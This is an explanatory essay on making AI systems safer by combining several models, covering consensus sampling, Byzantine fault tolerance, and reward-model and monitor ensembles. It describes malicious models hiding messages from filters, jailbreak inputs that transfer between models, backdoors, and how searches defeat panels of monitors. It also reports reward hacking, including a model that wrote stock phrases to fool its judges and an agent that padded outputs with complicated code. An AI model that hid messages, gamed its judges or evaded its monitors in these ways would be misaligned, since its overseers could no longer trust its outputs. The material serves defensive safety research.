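Inspecting prompts, outputs or the model itself is not always enough to ensure safety. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that filtering outputs is also intractable in one natural setting. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) concludes that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible in general. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

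These theorems show that undetectable harms are possible, but not that any model on sale produces them. They still limit the filter that Melo and colleagues proved safe, because its judge could not detect such harms.

Suppose a bad model hides a 20-digit number, which takes 67 bits, in its answer. An honest model has about one chance in 2^67 of writing a text that happens to decode to the same number. Only the bad model is therefore at all likely to write the harmful answers, and a program that compares the models can use this difference without knowing what the message is or how to decode it.

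### Consensus sampling

If two models separately write exactly the same answer, that answer is probably safe to use even if one of them is malicious, because the other one wrote it too. Long answers almost never match word for word, so Kalai and colleagues compare probabilities instead. If model A writes an answer that model B was just as likely to write, using that answer is about as safe as using one from B.

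The method needs the probability that each model would write a given answer. For a language model this is easy to calculate, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive words. The designer has *k* models, assumes that at least *s* of them are safe without knowing which, and sets a maximum number of rounds, *R*. Each round goes like this:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and have it generate a candidate answer.
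2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models gives to this candidate.
3. Divide the average of the *s* lowest probabilities by the average of all *k*. The result lies between 0 and 1.
4. Return the candidate with that probability. Otherwise discard it and start a new round.

If *R* rounds pass without an answer, the algorithm abstains, which means that it refuses to answer.

For example, suppose there are three models and three possible outputs, and the third output is harmful. Models A and B are safe and never produce the third output, while model C always does. The designer knows only that two of the three models are safe, not which two.

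| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two lowest | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average of all three | 0.367 | 0.30 | 0.333 |
| Chance of acceptance | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0 |

The algorithm draws the harmful output in a third of the rounds but never returns it, because two of the three models give it zero probability. Each round has a 25 per cent chance (0.367 × 0.68) of returning output 1 and a 20 per cent chance of returning output 2, which leaves a 55 per cent chance of no answer. The chance that all five rounds produce no answer is 0.55^5, or about 5 per cent. Choosing one of the three models at random would always produce an answer, but it would return the harmful output a third of the time.

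Real models are rarely perfectly safe. If A and B each gave the harmful output a probability of one in a million, the average of the two lowest probabilities would also be one in a million. This would be true whether C gave that output a probability of 1 or of one in a hundred, because a bad model can't raise the probabilities that the other models give.

### The bound on risk

The proof of safety takes only a few lines. Write *p*₍₁₎(*y*) for the lowest probability that any model gives to answer *y*, *p*₍₂₎(*y*) for the second lowest, and so on. The chance that a round draws *y* is the average of all *k* probabilities. The chance that it then accepts *y* is the average of the *s* lowest divided by that same average. When the two are multiplied, the average of all *k* cancels out:

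P(a round returns *y*) = (*p*₍₁₎(*y*) + … + *p*₍*s*₎(*y*)) / *s*.

Now take any *s* of the models. Their average probability for *y* cannot be lower than the average of the *s* lowest. Adding this up over all the harmful answers shows that the risk in one round is at most the average risk of those *s* models. This is true of every group of *s* models, including the safest one. There are at most *R* rounds, so

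P(harmful answer) ≤ *R* × (average risk of the safest *s* models).

The inequality holds for any set of harmful answers, so using it doesn't require a definition of "harmful". This is unusual among methods in this field, where the lack of a definition has been the main obstacle. The inequality also requires no assumptions about the remaining models, which can be incompetent, malicious or working together.

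The designer still has to choose *s*. If *s* is too high, the "safest *s*" will include an unsafe model and the bound may be useless. If *s* is 1, the bound requires only one safe model, but any single model can block any answer by giving it zero probability.

Kalai and colleagues also limit how much information the bad models can pass on. They prove that the bad models' influence is equivalent to looking at *R* candidates from the safe models and choosing which one, if any, the algorithm returns. A choice among *R* + 1 options carries at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits. With five rounds (*R* = 5), that is 2.6 bits per answer, far too little to convey a 67-bit number.

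### The price of an answer

An algorithm that always abstains is safe, so a bound on risk is of little use without a bound on how often the algorithm abstains. That bound depends on overlap, the degree to which the safe models assign probability to the same answers. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all answers, of the lower of their two probabilities. In the example, A and B have an overlap of 0.5 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.9. Overlap ranges from 0, for models that never give the same answer, to 1, for identical models.

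The worst thing that C can do to the others' answers is to give them all a probability of zero. The second-lowest probability for each answer is then still the lower of A's and B's, and averaging it with C's zero halves it. Each round therefore succeeds with a probability of at least half the overlap. With three models, two of them safe, this gives

P(abstain) ≤ (1 − overlap/2)^*R*.

The general version divides by *s* instead of 2 and uses the largest overlap among any *k* − *s* + 1 of the safe models. This requires at least *k* − *s* + 1 safe models, so a majority of the *k* models must be safe.

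At an overlap of 0.2, each round succeeds at least a tenth of the time, so the chance that all *R* rounds fail is at most 0.9^*R*. Bringing that bound below 10 per cent takes 22 rounds, which makes the bound on risk 22 times looser than for a single round. If the safe models do harm once in a million answers, the combination does harm at most 22 times in a million, which is still very low. If they do harm once in a thousand, the limit is 2.2 per cent. At an overlap of 0.02, bringing the bound on failure below 10 per cent takes 230 rounds.

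The factor of 22 is somewhat pessimistic, because the risk grows with the number of rounds the algorithm actually runs, and it seldom needs all 22. When each round has a one-in-ten chance of producing an answer, the algorithm runs about nine rounds on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any given set of models, no rule can abstain less often without weakening the worst-case guarantee.

### Two small experiments

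The first experiment used three simple programs instead of AI models, each producing strings of 64 zeros and ones. One safe program chose every bit by tossing a fair coin, and the other used a coin that came up 1 in 52 per cent of tosses. The unsafe program fixed up to 16 bits in secret positions to spell out a message. Kalai and colleagues ran 20,000 trials for each combination of message length and number of rounds.

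The algorithm suppressed longer messages more strongly, as the theory predicts. A one-bit message appears in half of all random strings, so its presence gives no grounds for rejecting a string. A 16-bit message appears by chance in about 1 string in 65,000, and the theorem limits it to about 1 answer in 9,000 even after five rounds. The algorithm also abstained less often when it ran more rounds.

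The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images, with 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two sources produced ordinary images. The third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each of its images, which looked no different from the others. A decoder with the key recovered the whole number from all 150 of these images.

| | Abstained | Returned an image with a hidden number |
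|---|---|---|
| Random choice of source | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, 1 round | 37% | 0% |
| 2 rounds | 23% | 0% |
| 3 rounds | 10% | 0% |
| 4 rounds | 0% | 0% |

The test produced no harmful images from 30 prompts, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 12 per cent. The set-up was also very favourable. The two safe sources were the same model run twice, so their overlap was 1. The bad source gave a probability of 1 to its own image and zero to every other, which made it easy to outvote. Kalai and colleagues present the test only as a check that the mechanism works on real images. It didn't include models from different developers, so it couldn't show whether they would overlap enough.

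### Agreeing when safe and differing when unsafe

The main practical difficulty is that overlap can shrink very quickly as answers get longer. Suppose that two models write equally good text, but at certain points each has a choice between two phrasings. One model picks the first phrasing 60 per cent of the time and the other picks it 40 per cent of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 for a single choice, about 0.04 for 100 choices and about 1 in 20,000 for 400. At that level, it would take more than 80,000 rounds to bring the abstention bound below 10 per cent, even though the models differ only in a harmless matter of style.

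Good language models may do better than this, because they tend to continue a text in the style in which it began. If the first half uses one kind of punctuation, both models will probably keep to it. But Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Vyas and others that found little overlap even between models trained by identical methods. They expect much more overlap for tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas, but these outputs also have the least room for a hidden message. The algorithm will abstain most on long texts and programs, which is where the undetectable harms are.

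Most of their suggestions for increasing overlap steer all the models towards the same standard way of answering. One is to have a small model, too weak to hide anything clever, write the final answer, while different large models give it short hints and then check whether the result is valid. Another is to train large models to stay close to the small one's way of writing. A third is to accept candidates more readily, on the grounds that an attacker who doesn't know the other models will probably fall well short of the worst case. Multiplying the chance of acceptance by up to 2^*L* makes abstention much rarer but lets through up to *L* more bits.

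The models have to agree when they are safe and differ when they are unsafe, which is difficult to achieve. Littlewood and Miller's theory of separately written programs required only the second condition, because a calculation has one right answer and correct programs therefore agree automatically. Two safe essays on the same subject, however, can have hardly a sentence in common. Making the safe answers more alike may also make the models' flaws more alike. For example, if every model learns to imitate the same small model, any bias or backdoor in the small model becomes a common cause of failure.

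A more promising approach would be to standardise only what doesn't matter for safety, such as format and phrasing, and to keep the models' training data, developers and methods as different as possible. Nobody has yet shown how far format and phrasing can be separated from what does matter for safety. It would also help to know how often current models from different companies overlap on useful tasks, which anyone with access to their output probabilities could measure fairly easily.

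When most of the models share a flaw, consensus sampling provides no protection. If all three models in the example gave the harmful output a probability of 0.3, a single round would return it 30 per cent of the time. The algorithm would be no more likely to abstain, because it does so only when the models differ. The evidence that language models share mistakes is therefore a serious problem for this method, though most of it concerns wrong answers to test questions rather than failures such as hidden messages. There is no particular reason to expect two models that make the same mistake about a battle to hide the same number in the same way, unless somebody has tampered with both or they have learned to cooperate.

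For ordinary mistakes, a system can at least test an agreement before relying on it. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes ProbeGuard, a method for groups of medical models that discuss a question over several rounds. Once the models agree, ProbeGuard checks whether their reasons support one another and shows them retrieved counter-evidence. The models abandoned a wrong consensus in 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of cases and a correct one in only 3.3 to 5.5 per cent. An abandoned consensus is therefore a useful warning sign, but the models kept to a wrong consensus in roughly three-quarters or more of cases.

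Consensus sampling also discards good answers that only one model could have produced, so it will almost certainly reject a brilliant proof that the other models would never have written. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because the model that produces such an answer could also be the malicious one. In mathematics, a proof checker removes the need for consensus, but most other work has no such checker.

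Finally, the guarantees apply to one answer at a time. With 22 rounds, the limit on leakage is about 4.5 bits per answer, so after 15 answers the theorem would no longer rule out the leak of a 67-bit number. The method also doesn't cover harms that emerge only over a long exchange or across society, such as a slight bias in thousands of hiring decisions, because no single answer causes the harm.

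### Always giving an answer

Frequent refusals would make many products useless. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It runs the same rounds but records the rejected candidates. If all *R* rounds fail, it shortlists up to *s* candidates that had the highest chances of acceptance. It then adds up the *k* − *s* highest probabilities that the models gave each one and returns the candidate with the largest total.

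The bound on risk then has a second term:

P(harmful answer) ≤ *R* × (average risk of the safe models) + P(all *R* rounds fail) × P(the final choice is harmful).

The chance that every round fails shrinks exponentially as *R* grows, so the paper treats the second term as negligible. But how fast it shrinks depends on how much the safe models overlap. If they hardly overlap, almost every answer comes from the final choice, and the second term is most of the risk.

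The final choice also relies on the highest probabilities, which bad models can most easily inflate. In the three-output example, ordinary consensus sampling abstains in about 5 per cent of runs after five rounds and never does harm. The new method would replace those abstentions with safe answers in about 3.3 per cent of all runs and harmful ones in about 1.7 per cent. The harmful output reaches the shortlist of two whenever fewer than two of the five rejected candidates are safe. The method then chooses it because model C gave it a probability of 1.

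In the paper's simulations, the new method gave far more answers from safe models, and also more from unsafe ones. The researchers based the safe models on the output probabilities of three small Qwen models and made the unsafe ones by perturbing these. The table gives results per 100 questions when safe models were in the majority. In the last two columns, the unsafe models also colluded.

| | Original | New method | Original, collusion | New method, collusion |
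|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 20.4 | 82.9 | 1.5 | 67.9 |
| Answer from an unsafe model | 7.8 | 17.1 | 15.6 | 32.1 |
| No answer | 71.8 | 0 | 83.0 | 0 |

Which method looks better depends on the consequences of a refusal. Among the answers that users receive, the new method's are more likely to come from a safe model (83 per cent against 72 per cent without collusion). But the new method also gives users about twice as many answers from unsafe models. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but a system that writes security software would usually do better to refuse and call a person.

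These figures show which models wrote the answers, not whether the answers were harmful, so they don't test the theorem directly. An unsafe model can write a harmless answer, and consensus sampling is designed to let such answers through.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* adds a feedback procedure that stops using a model for similar tasks after someone finds that one of its earlier answers was unsafe. The procedure identified unsafe models with an average accuracy of around 90 per cent. It could help with harms that people discover later, but not with a hidden message that nobody ever finds.

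### Byzantine fault tolerance

Computer scientists studied how to combine components of unknown reliability long before language models existed. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes several generals around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger, and some of whom are traitors. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's plan. The traitors represent faulty computers that may do anything, including sending conflicting information to different parts of the system. Engineers now call such failures Byzantine faults.

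Three generals cannot cope with even one traitor. Suppose the commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant reports being ordered to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to attack. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who was ordered to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

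With four generals, the three lieutenants can tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two reports are still correct. If the commander lies, the three loyal lieutenants all compare the same three reports and reach the same decision. In general, coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, so fewer than a third can be traitors. The limit disappears if the generals can sign their messages with signatures nobody can forge, because a commander who gives contradictory orders then leaves proof.

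Consensus sampling can work with only a bare majority of safe models because its task is easier. One trusted program reads every model's probabilities, so no model can send conflicting information to different recipients, and the models don't have to agree with one another. The program is a single point of failure, but it is short and simple enough that someone could plausibly verify it.

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose using the older method for AI. A system that must survive *f* faulty modules would have 3*f* + 1 of them, preferably with different designs and training data, and would act only when enough of them agreed. Surviving one fault takes four modules and about four times the computing power. They report no experiments.

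One of their examples is a self-driving car with five modules. Four take an object on the road for a plastic bag, the fifth takes it for a person, and the car follows the majority and drives on. This is the right decision if the fifth module is faulty, but if the other four are making the same mistake, the car hits somebody. When braking is much less dangerous than driving on, letting any one module stop the car may be safer than a vote, even though it causes more false alarms.

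A designer can use the 3*f* + 1 rule to work out how many faulty modules a system can survive, but not how many are likely to be faulty at once. Castro and Liskov made the method fast enough for everyday computing in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999), which explicitly assumes that failures are independent. To make that assumption reasonable under attack, they recommend giving each computer its own software, password and administrator, all different from those of the others. deVadoss and Artzt concede that the guarantee no longer holds if one flaw affects more than *f* modules, and that modules with the same flawed objective could "consistently agree on a bad decision".

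Language models also fit the theory less well than ordinary computers do. Lamport and colleagues point out that majority voting assumes that all working processors produce the same output from the same input, which two good language models rarely do. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing the outputs to a short list of commands or labels before voting. This suits a car, which can brake, continue or swerve, but it is hard to see how it would work when the output is a long program.

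Leaving language models to reach agreement has not worked well either. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4 to 16 agents try to settle on one whole number between 0 and 50. No agent had a preferred number, and none was malicious in the first 600 runs, yet only 41.6 per cent of those runs ended in a valid agreement. Larger groups did worse, and mentioning that malicious agents might exist lowered the better model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. When the researchers added malicious agents, the groups mostly ran out of time instead of agreeing on a bad value, which is the safer way to fail if the system can wait.

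An ordinary program can fix much of this. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest agents and a few malicious ones, and added a classical filter that discards the highest and lowest proposals before each agent sees them. In one set of tests, with ten runs per setting, the filter removed six proposals from each end, and the honest agents agreed in every run with zero, two or four malicious agents. Without the filter, they agreed in 60, 30 and 20 per cent of runs respectively. Both studies used small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better. But there is little reason to leave the combining to the models if a few lines of code can do it reliably.

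Some groups of agents have withstood far more traitors than the theory guarantees they can. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of seven agents kept their consensus on school mathematics problems with as many as six malicious members, probably because an agent can check a sum itself instead of counting votes. The result is consistent with the one-third limit, which describes the worst that traitors could do rather than what they usually do. For example, the malicious agents in Anand and Pappas's game pushed their proposals towards 0 or 50, where the filter was certain to remove them. Anand and Pappas note that a cleverer adversary could evade the filter by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range.

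## What happens when something searches for a shared weakness

Most of the failure rates so far come from test questions or random inputs that were not chosen to make the systems fail. In use, AI systems often face cases found by a search. An attacker can try inputs until one gets through. A program that generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one is also searching, and so is a training process, even when nobody intends harm.

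### Random cases and selected cases

Suppose that an AI model writes plans, several monitors score each plan for safety, and 1 plan in 1,000 is dangerous but fools every monitor. If the model writes a single plan, the chance of this is 0.1 per cent. If it writes 5,000, the chance that at least one of them fools every monitor is

1 − 0.999^5000 = 0.993,

and on average there will be five such plans.

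If the system then picks one of the 5,000 plans at random, the risk is still 1 in 1,000. But if it picks the plan with the highest score, and the monitors give the dangerous plans 9.5 out of 10 and no other plan more than 9, it picks a dangerous plan 99.3 per cent of the time. If the dangerous plans score 8 and some safe plan scores 9, it never picks a dangerous one. The co-failure rate on random plans is the same in both cases, so a designer who knows only that rate can't tell which will happen.

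Better monitors help less than one might expect. If only 1 plan in 10,000 fooled every monitor, a search over 5,000 plans would still find such a plan 39 per cent of the time, and a search over 50,000 would find one 99.3 per cent of the time.

A random test can easily miss flaws that matter in a search. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies language models trained on the verdicts of another language model, the judge. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 responses (about 1 in 9,200) showed any of 14 kinds of pattern associated with tricking the judge. A random sample of 1,000 responses would have had about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model produces it and the judge rewards it. But on a hard problem, a response that uses the trick may be the only one in its group of attempts to earn any reward, and training then favours it strongly.

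### Searching against a panel of judges

How much does a panel of judges help against such a search? Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a program that generates *K* candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from *J* judges. In the simplest version of their model, each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error that all the judges share plus a private error. The variance of the average error is then

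*v* = Var(shared) + Var(private)/*J*.

Adding judges reduces the second term but not the first. Only errors that differ between candidate answers matter, because a judge that overrates every answer to a question by the same amount doesn't change which one wins.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that one exceeds *t* falls roughly like e^(−*t*²/2*v*). The largest of *K* errors is therefore near the value of *t* where *K* × e^(−*t*²/2*v*) = 1, which is *t* = √(2*v* ln *K*). Afrin and Shihab prove that, on average, the winning answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most this amount, apart from any constant offset. The table applies the formula to judges whose errors each have a standard deviation of one point. The correlated judges' effective number of votes is 1.5, roughly what Afrin and Shihab found for one panel of four real judges.

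| Judges | Limit with 5,000 candidates | Limit with 5 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| Four, independent | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Four, correlated | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Any number, equally correlated | at least 3.1 | at least 4.1 |

The limit grows only slowly with the size of the search, but this assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. A single trick that earns a perfect score from every judge would break that assumption.

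As with votes, disagreement among the judges doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates an answer by 3 points, its scores look the same as those of an answer that is 3 points better, and distinguishing the two requires outside evidence about quality.

In a test with real judges, a small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 37 per cent of the problems. Selecting an answer by the average score of five judges gave a correct one for 10.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 7.2 per cent for a typical single judge. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not beat a plain average by more than chance could explain.

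### Why one input can fool many models

Research on deliberate attacks began with image classifiers. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a change too small for people to notice could make a network mislabel an image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples and say that one transfers if it also fools a model it wasn't made for. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reported single changes that worked on most images and transferred to other networks.

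*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) offers an explanation for why separately trained networks make the same mistakes. Images contain patterns that help predict the right label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Because these patterns are in the data, networks trained separately are likely to rely on many of the same ones. The data is then a common cause of failure, and using a different network design does not remove it.

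*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) describes two imagined networks that give the same output for every input but represent inputs differently inside. Any change to an input must change both outputs identically. A change to one network's internal numbers will usually have a different effect in the other, where those numbers have different meanings. The paper's experiments with image classifiers and language models fit this account. Outside attackers can usually change only the input, so using models that differ internally but respond alike offers little protection against them.

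Attacks written for one language model often work on others, but their success varies widely. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models that handle both images and text. Harmful inputs written for two of them worked on the others anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of the time, and seemed to work better on models built on the same language model as the original target.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open models from three families with 10,329 inputs meant to get past safety training. They also measured how far each pair of models agreed on which ordinary prompts resemble one another. When two models agreed more, an input's strength against one better predicted whether it would defeat the other. Every very similar pair fit this pattern, but some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses, so low similarity is not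 evidence of safety. When the researchers made two models more alike, more inputs transferred between them, which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

A backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is different because somebody has to plant it in each model. If a designer uses consensus sampling with five models and counts on three being safe, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least three of the five. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against backdoors than against inputs that get past safety training, since some of those inputs work on many companies' models. But a backdoor could still spread from one source if several developers trained on the same tampered data.

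### Combining weak defences

Several weak defences together might stop adversarial examples even if no single defence does. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea with small image classifiers. It distinguished an attacker who ignores the defences from one who knows about them and adapts.

One defence compares a classifier's answers on an image and on simplified versions of it, and raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. Its developers had reported 99.74 per cent accuracy against attacks that took no account of it. An attack that He and colleagues adapted to the defence got past it on every handwritten-digit image they tried.

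They also combined three detectors that other researchers had developed separately, and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. Without the detectors, an attacker had to change an image by 0.11 on a standard measure of distance to fool the system. With all three, the change had to be 0.18, about 60 per cent larger but still too small for people to notice. Inputs made to fool one detector also fooled another between 18 and 96 per cent of the time, depending on the pair.

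The attacker in these tests knew everything about the classifier and its defences, whereas people who attack a commercial system usually know less. *ATHENA* (2020) argues in response that two or three weak defences are too few to work against every kind of attack, and that a larger and more varied set can fill the gaps. This is plausible for weaknesses that only some of the defences have.

### Training as a search

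In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people cannot rate every answer, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then use its scores to train the first model. At first, both the scores and the real quality of the answers rise. If training continues, the scores may keep rising while the quality falls. This is called over-optimisation, and exploiting the reward model's mistakes to get higher scores is called reward hacking.

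A reward model can be accurate on average and still make errors that training exploits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the model has to be reliable on the answers that optimizing for high scores leads to, which may be very different from the answers that people rated.

Training normally includes a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, describe the result of training with this formula, where *r*(*y*) is the reward for answer *y*:

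new probability of *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × e^(*r*(*y*)/λ).

Suppose the reward model gives every answer the same score, except that it wrongly gives one extra point to the 1 answer in 1,000 that has a particular flaw. Training then raises the share of flawed answers from 0.1 per cent to 0.27 per cent when λ is 1, to 13 per cent when λ is 0.2, and to 96 per cent when λ is 0.1. Lowering λ strengthens the optimisation but leaves the reward model unchanged.

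Using several reward models seems a natural remedy. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five from the same starting model on the same data, with different random seeds. They used a much larger reward model in place of human raters so that they could measure "true" quality cheaply. In some runs they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training data, because real raters often disagree.

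In one test, the system generated up to 12,500 answers to a prompt and kept the one that the ensemble scored highest. Over-optimisation did not occur when the ensemble used the lowest of the five scores, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. It did occur with the plain average when some of the labels were wrong. Final quality was up to about 30 per cent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75 per cent higher when they were not. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

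This was a favourable test, because the mislabelling was random. Human raters also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring long answers, and every reward model trained on their ratings can learn these mistakes.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human ratings for two of their three tasks and were less optimistic. They also tested whether it matters when the reward models begin to differ. A model first learns from a large body of text (pretraining) and then from a smaller set of examples of the task (fine-tuning). The researchers pretrained five models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

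All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two with different pretraining each selected the best of 16 answers, their selections differed more than half the time on the two tasks with human ratings. In a summarisation test, a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with the original model's. It rated the selected summary higher 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3 per cent when five that differed only in fine-tuning did, and 90 per cent when five that differed in pretraining did. The ensemble's gain over a single model was therefore more than twice as large when its members differed in pretraining. Even these members were pretrained on samples of the same collection of web text, so larger differences might help more.

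Some flaws survived in every ensemble because all its members shared them. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of a chatbot's answers were formatted as lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the answers that people had preferred. On another task, summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid numerical errors.

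Later work explains this result and extends it to other kinds of judge. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble of *n* reward models grows, the result of training on it approaches that of training on the models' long-run average, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. A large ensemble is therefore nearly as good as a perfect reward model if that average is correct, but it keeps any bias its members share. In the example above, if every member overrated a flaw by one point and λ were 0.1, the flaw would still appear in more than 96 per cent of the answers, even with a million reward models.

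In an experiment reported in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), a model learned to fool a panel of judges from different developers. Rentschler and Roberts trained a small model on school mathematics without giving it the right answers. Its reward depended on how confident a judge was that each solution was correct. When the model judged itself, accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, but with further training accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write stock phrases insisting that its answer must be right. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the model's own verdicts with those of three other judges from different developers. The reward became less erratic, but accuracy collapsed again because the model found phrases that most of the judges accepted. The judges were all small, and stronger ones may be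 harder to fool.

### Making the search more expensive

Adding monitors increases the number of attempts an attacker needs, but only up to a limit set by the weakness the monitors share. Suppose that each monitor independently misses 1 input in 10, and that all of them miss 1 in 1,000 for a shared reason. An attacker who tries inputs at random needs about 10 attempts on average to get past one monitor, 500 to get past three and 990 to get past five. Getting past five monitors would take 100,000 attempts if they had no shared weakness, but because they do, the average can't rise above 1,000 however many monitors are added.

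*UMM-RM* (2025) notes that ensembles of reward models often cost more to train or run than a single model, and describes cheaper designs in which the members share most of their parameters. Given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about pretraining, this sharing probably reduces the diversity that makes an ensemble useful.

Real attackers also rarely search at random. They can learn from each attempt and reuse an input that works. Making attacks harder therefore helps most when the defender can notice repeated attempts and block whoever is making them. Training has no such limit, since a long run produces huge numbers of answers and nobody stops it because of repeated attempts.

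All of this assumes the attacker must get past every monitor. If the systems act separately and one failure is enough for an attack to succeed, a larger and more varied set gives the attacker more weaknesses to choose from.

### Choosing members at random

An attacker who knows which monitor will check an input can prepare for that monitor. The defender can instead choose a monitor at random for each input, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose a company can run only one of two monitors on each input, and an attacker has two kinds of input. The table shows how often each kind gets through.

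| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Monitor 2 | 30% | 70% |

If the company always uses monitor 1, the attacker sends input A and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If it always uses monitor 2, the attacker sends input B and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Now let the company use monitor 1 with probability *q*. The success rates are

input A: 0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.6*q*

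input B: 0.1*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*) = 0.7 − 0.6*q*.

These are both 50 per cent when *q* is 1/3. Any other value of *q* makes one of the inputs more successful, so 50 per cent is the best the company can guarantee. This holds even if the attacker knows the probabilities, as long as the individual choices remain unpredictable.

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that, under its assumptions about the attacker, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst case than any fixed classifier. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that if the attacker and the defender can both randomise, they can always get as close as they like to an equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing its strategy. Finding a good mixture is harder. According to *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*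 (2023), several general methods for solving games of this type do not work for this one.

Randomising gives no protection against an input that defeats every member. If the attacker finds an input C that gets past either monitor 80 per cent of the time, the attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time whatever *q* is. The company would do just as well by always using monitor 2.

The protection also weakens if the attacker can try again, because each attempt brings a new random choice. An input that gets through half the time has a 97 per cent chance of getting through at least once in five attempts. Keeping a fixed choice of monitor secret has a similar weakness, since an attacker can learn from repeated attempts. An input that transfers well between monitors may also work even if the attacker doesn't know which one is in use.

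If the company can afford both monitors, it should usually run both and let either one block an input. No input can get past both more often than it gets past whichever monitor blocks it more often, so A would succeed at most 30 per cent of the time and B at most 10 per cent. Choosing a monitor at random is mainly useful when running every monitor would cost too much or block too many harmless inputs.

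Choosing a reward model at random for each answer adds little in training, because the process uses every model many times and ends up roughly maximising their average score. It is more useful to keep one reward model out of training and use it as a check. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a reward model's top-scoring answers scored much lower on reward models with different pretraining than on those with the same pretraining. A held-out model can therefore reveal over-optimisation. But if developers repeatedly adjust the training until the answers pass this check, they are searching for the held-out model's weaknesses too.

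### Making the members differ

Designers can also train the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses. Warren He and colleagues tested one such design, in which some classifiers specialised in the groups of digits that attacks most often confused. This was meant to ensure that no single input would fool all the specialists and the general classifier. Their attack still succeeded on every image, though it had to change the images 81 per cent more than for an ordinary classifier. The specialists differed in their responses to attacks the designers already knew, which did not include this one.

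It is also hard to tell whether such training has worked. In Afrin and Shihab's model, the obvious measure, disagreement among the judges, reflects only their private errors. Adding random noise to every judge would increase disagreement without reducing the shared error.

Checks that rely on different evidence are more promising. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent learned during training to confuse a language-model judge by filling its output with increasingly complicated code. The developers added a separate check on the style of the output, and the trick stopped working. But they already knew about the trick, so this doesn't show that the new check would have stopped one they hadn't seen.

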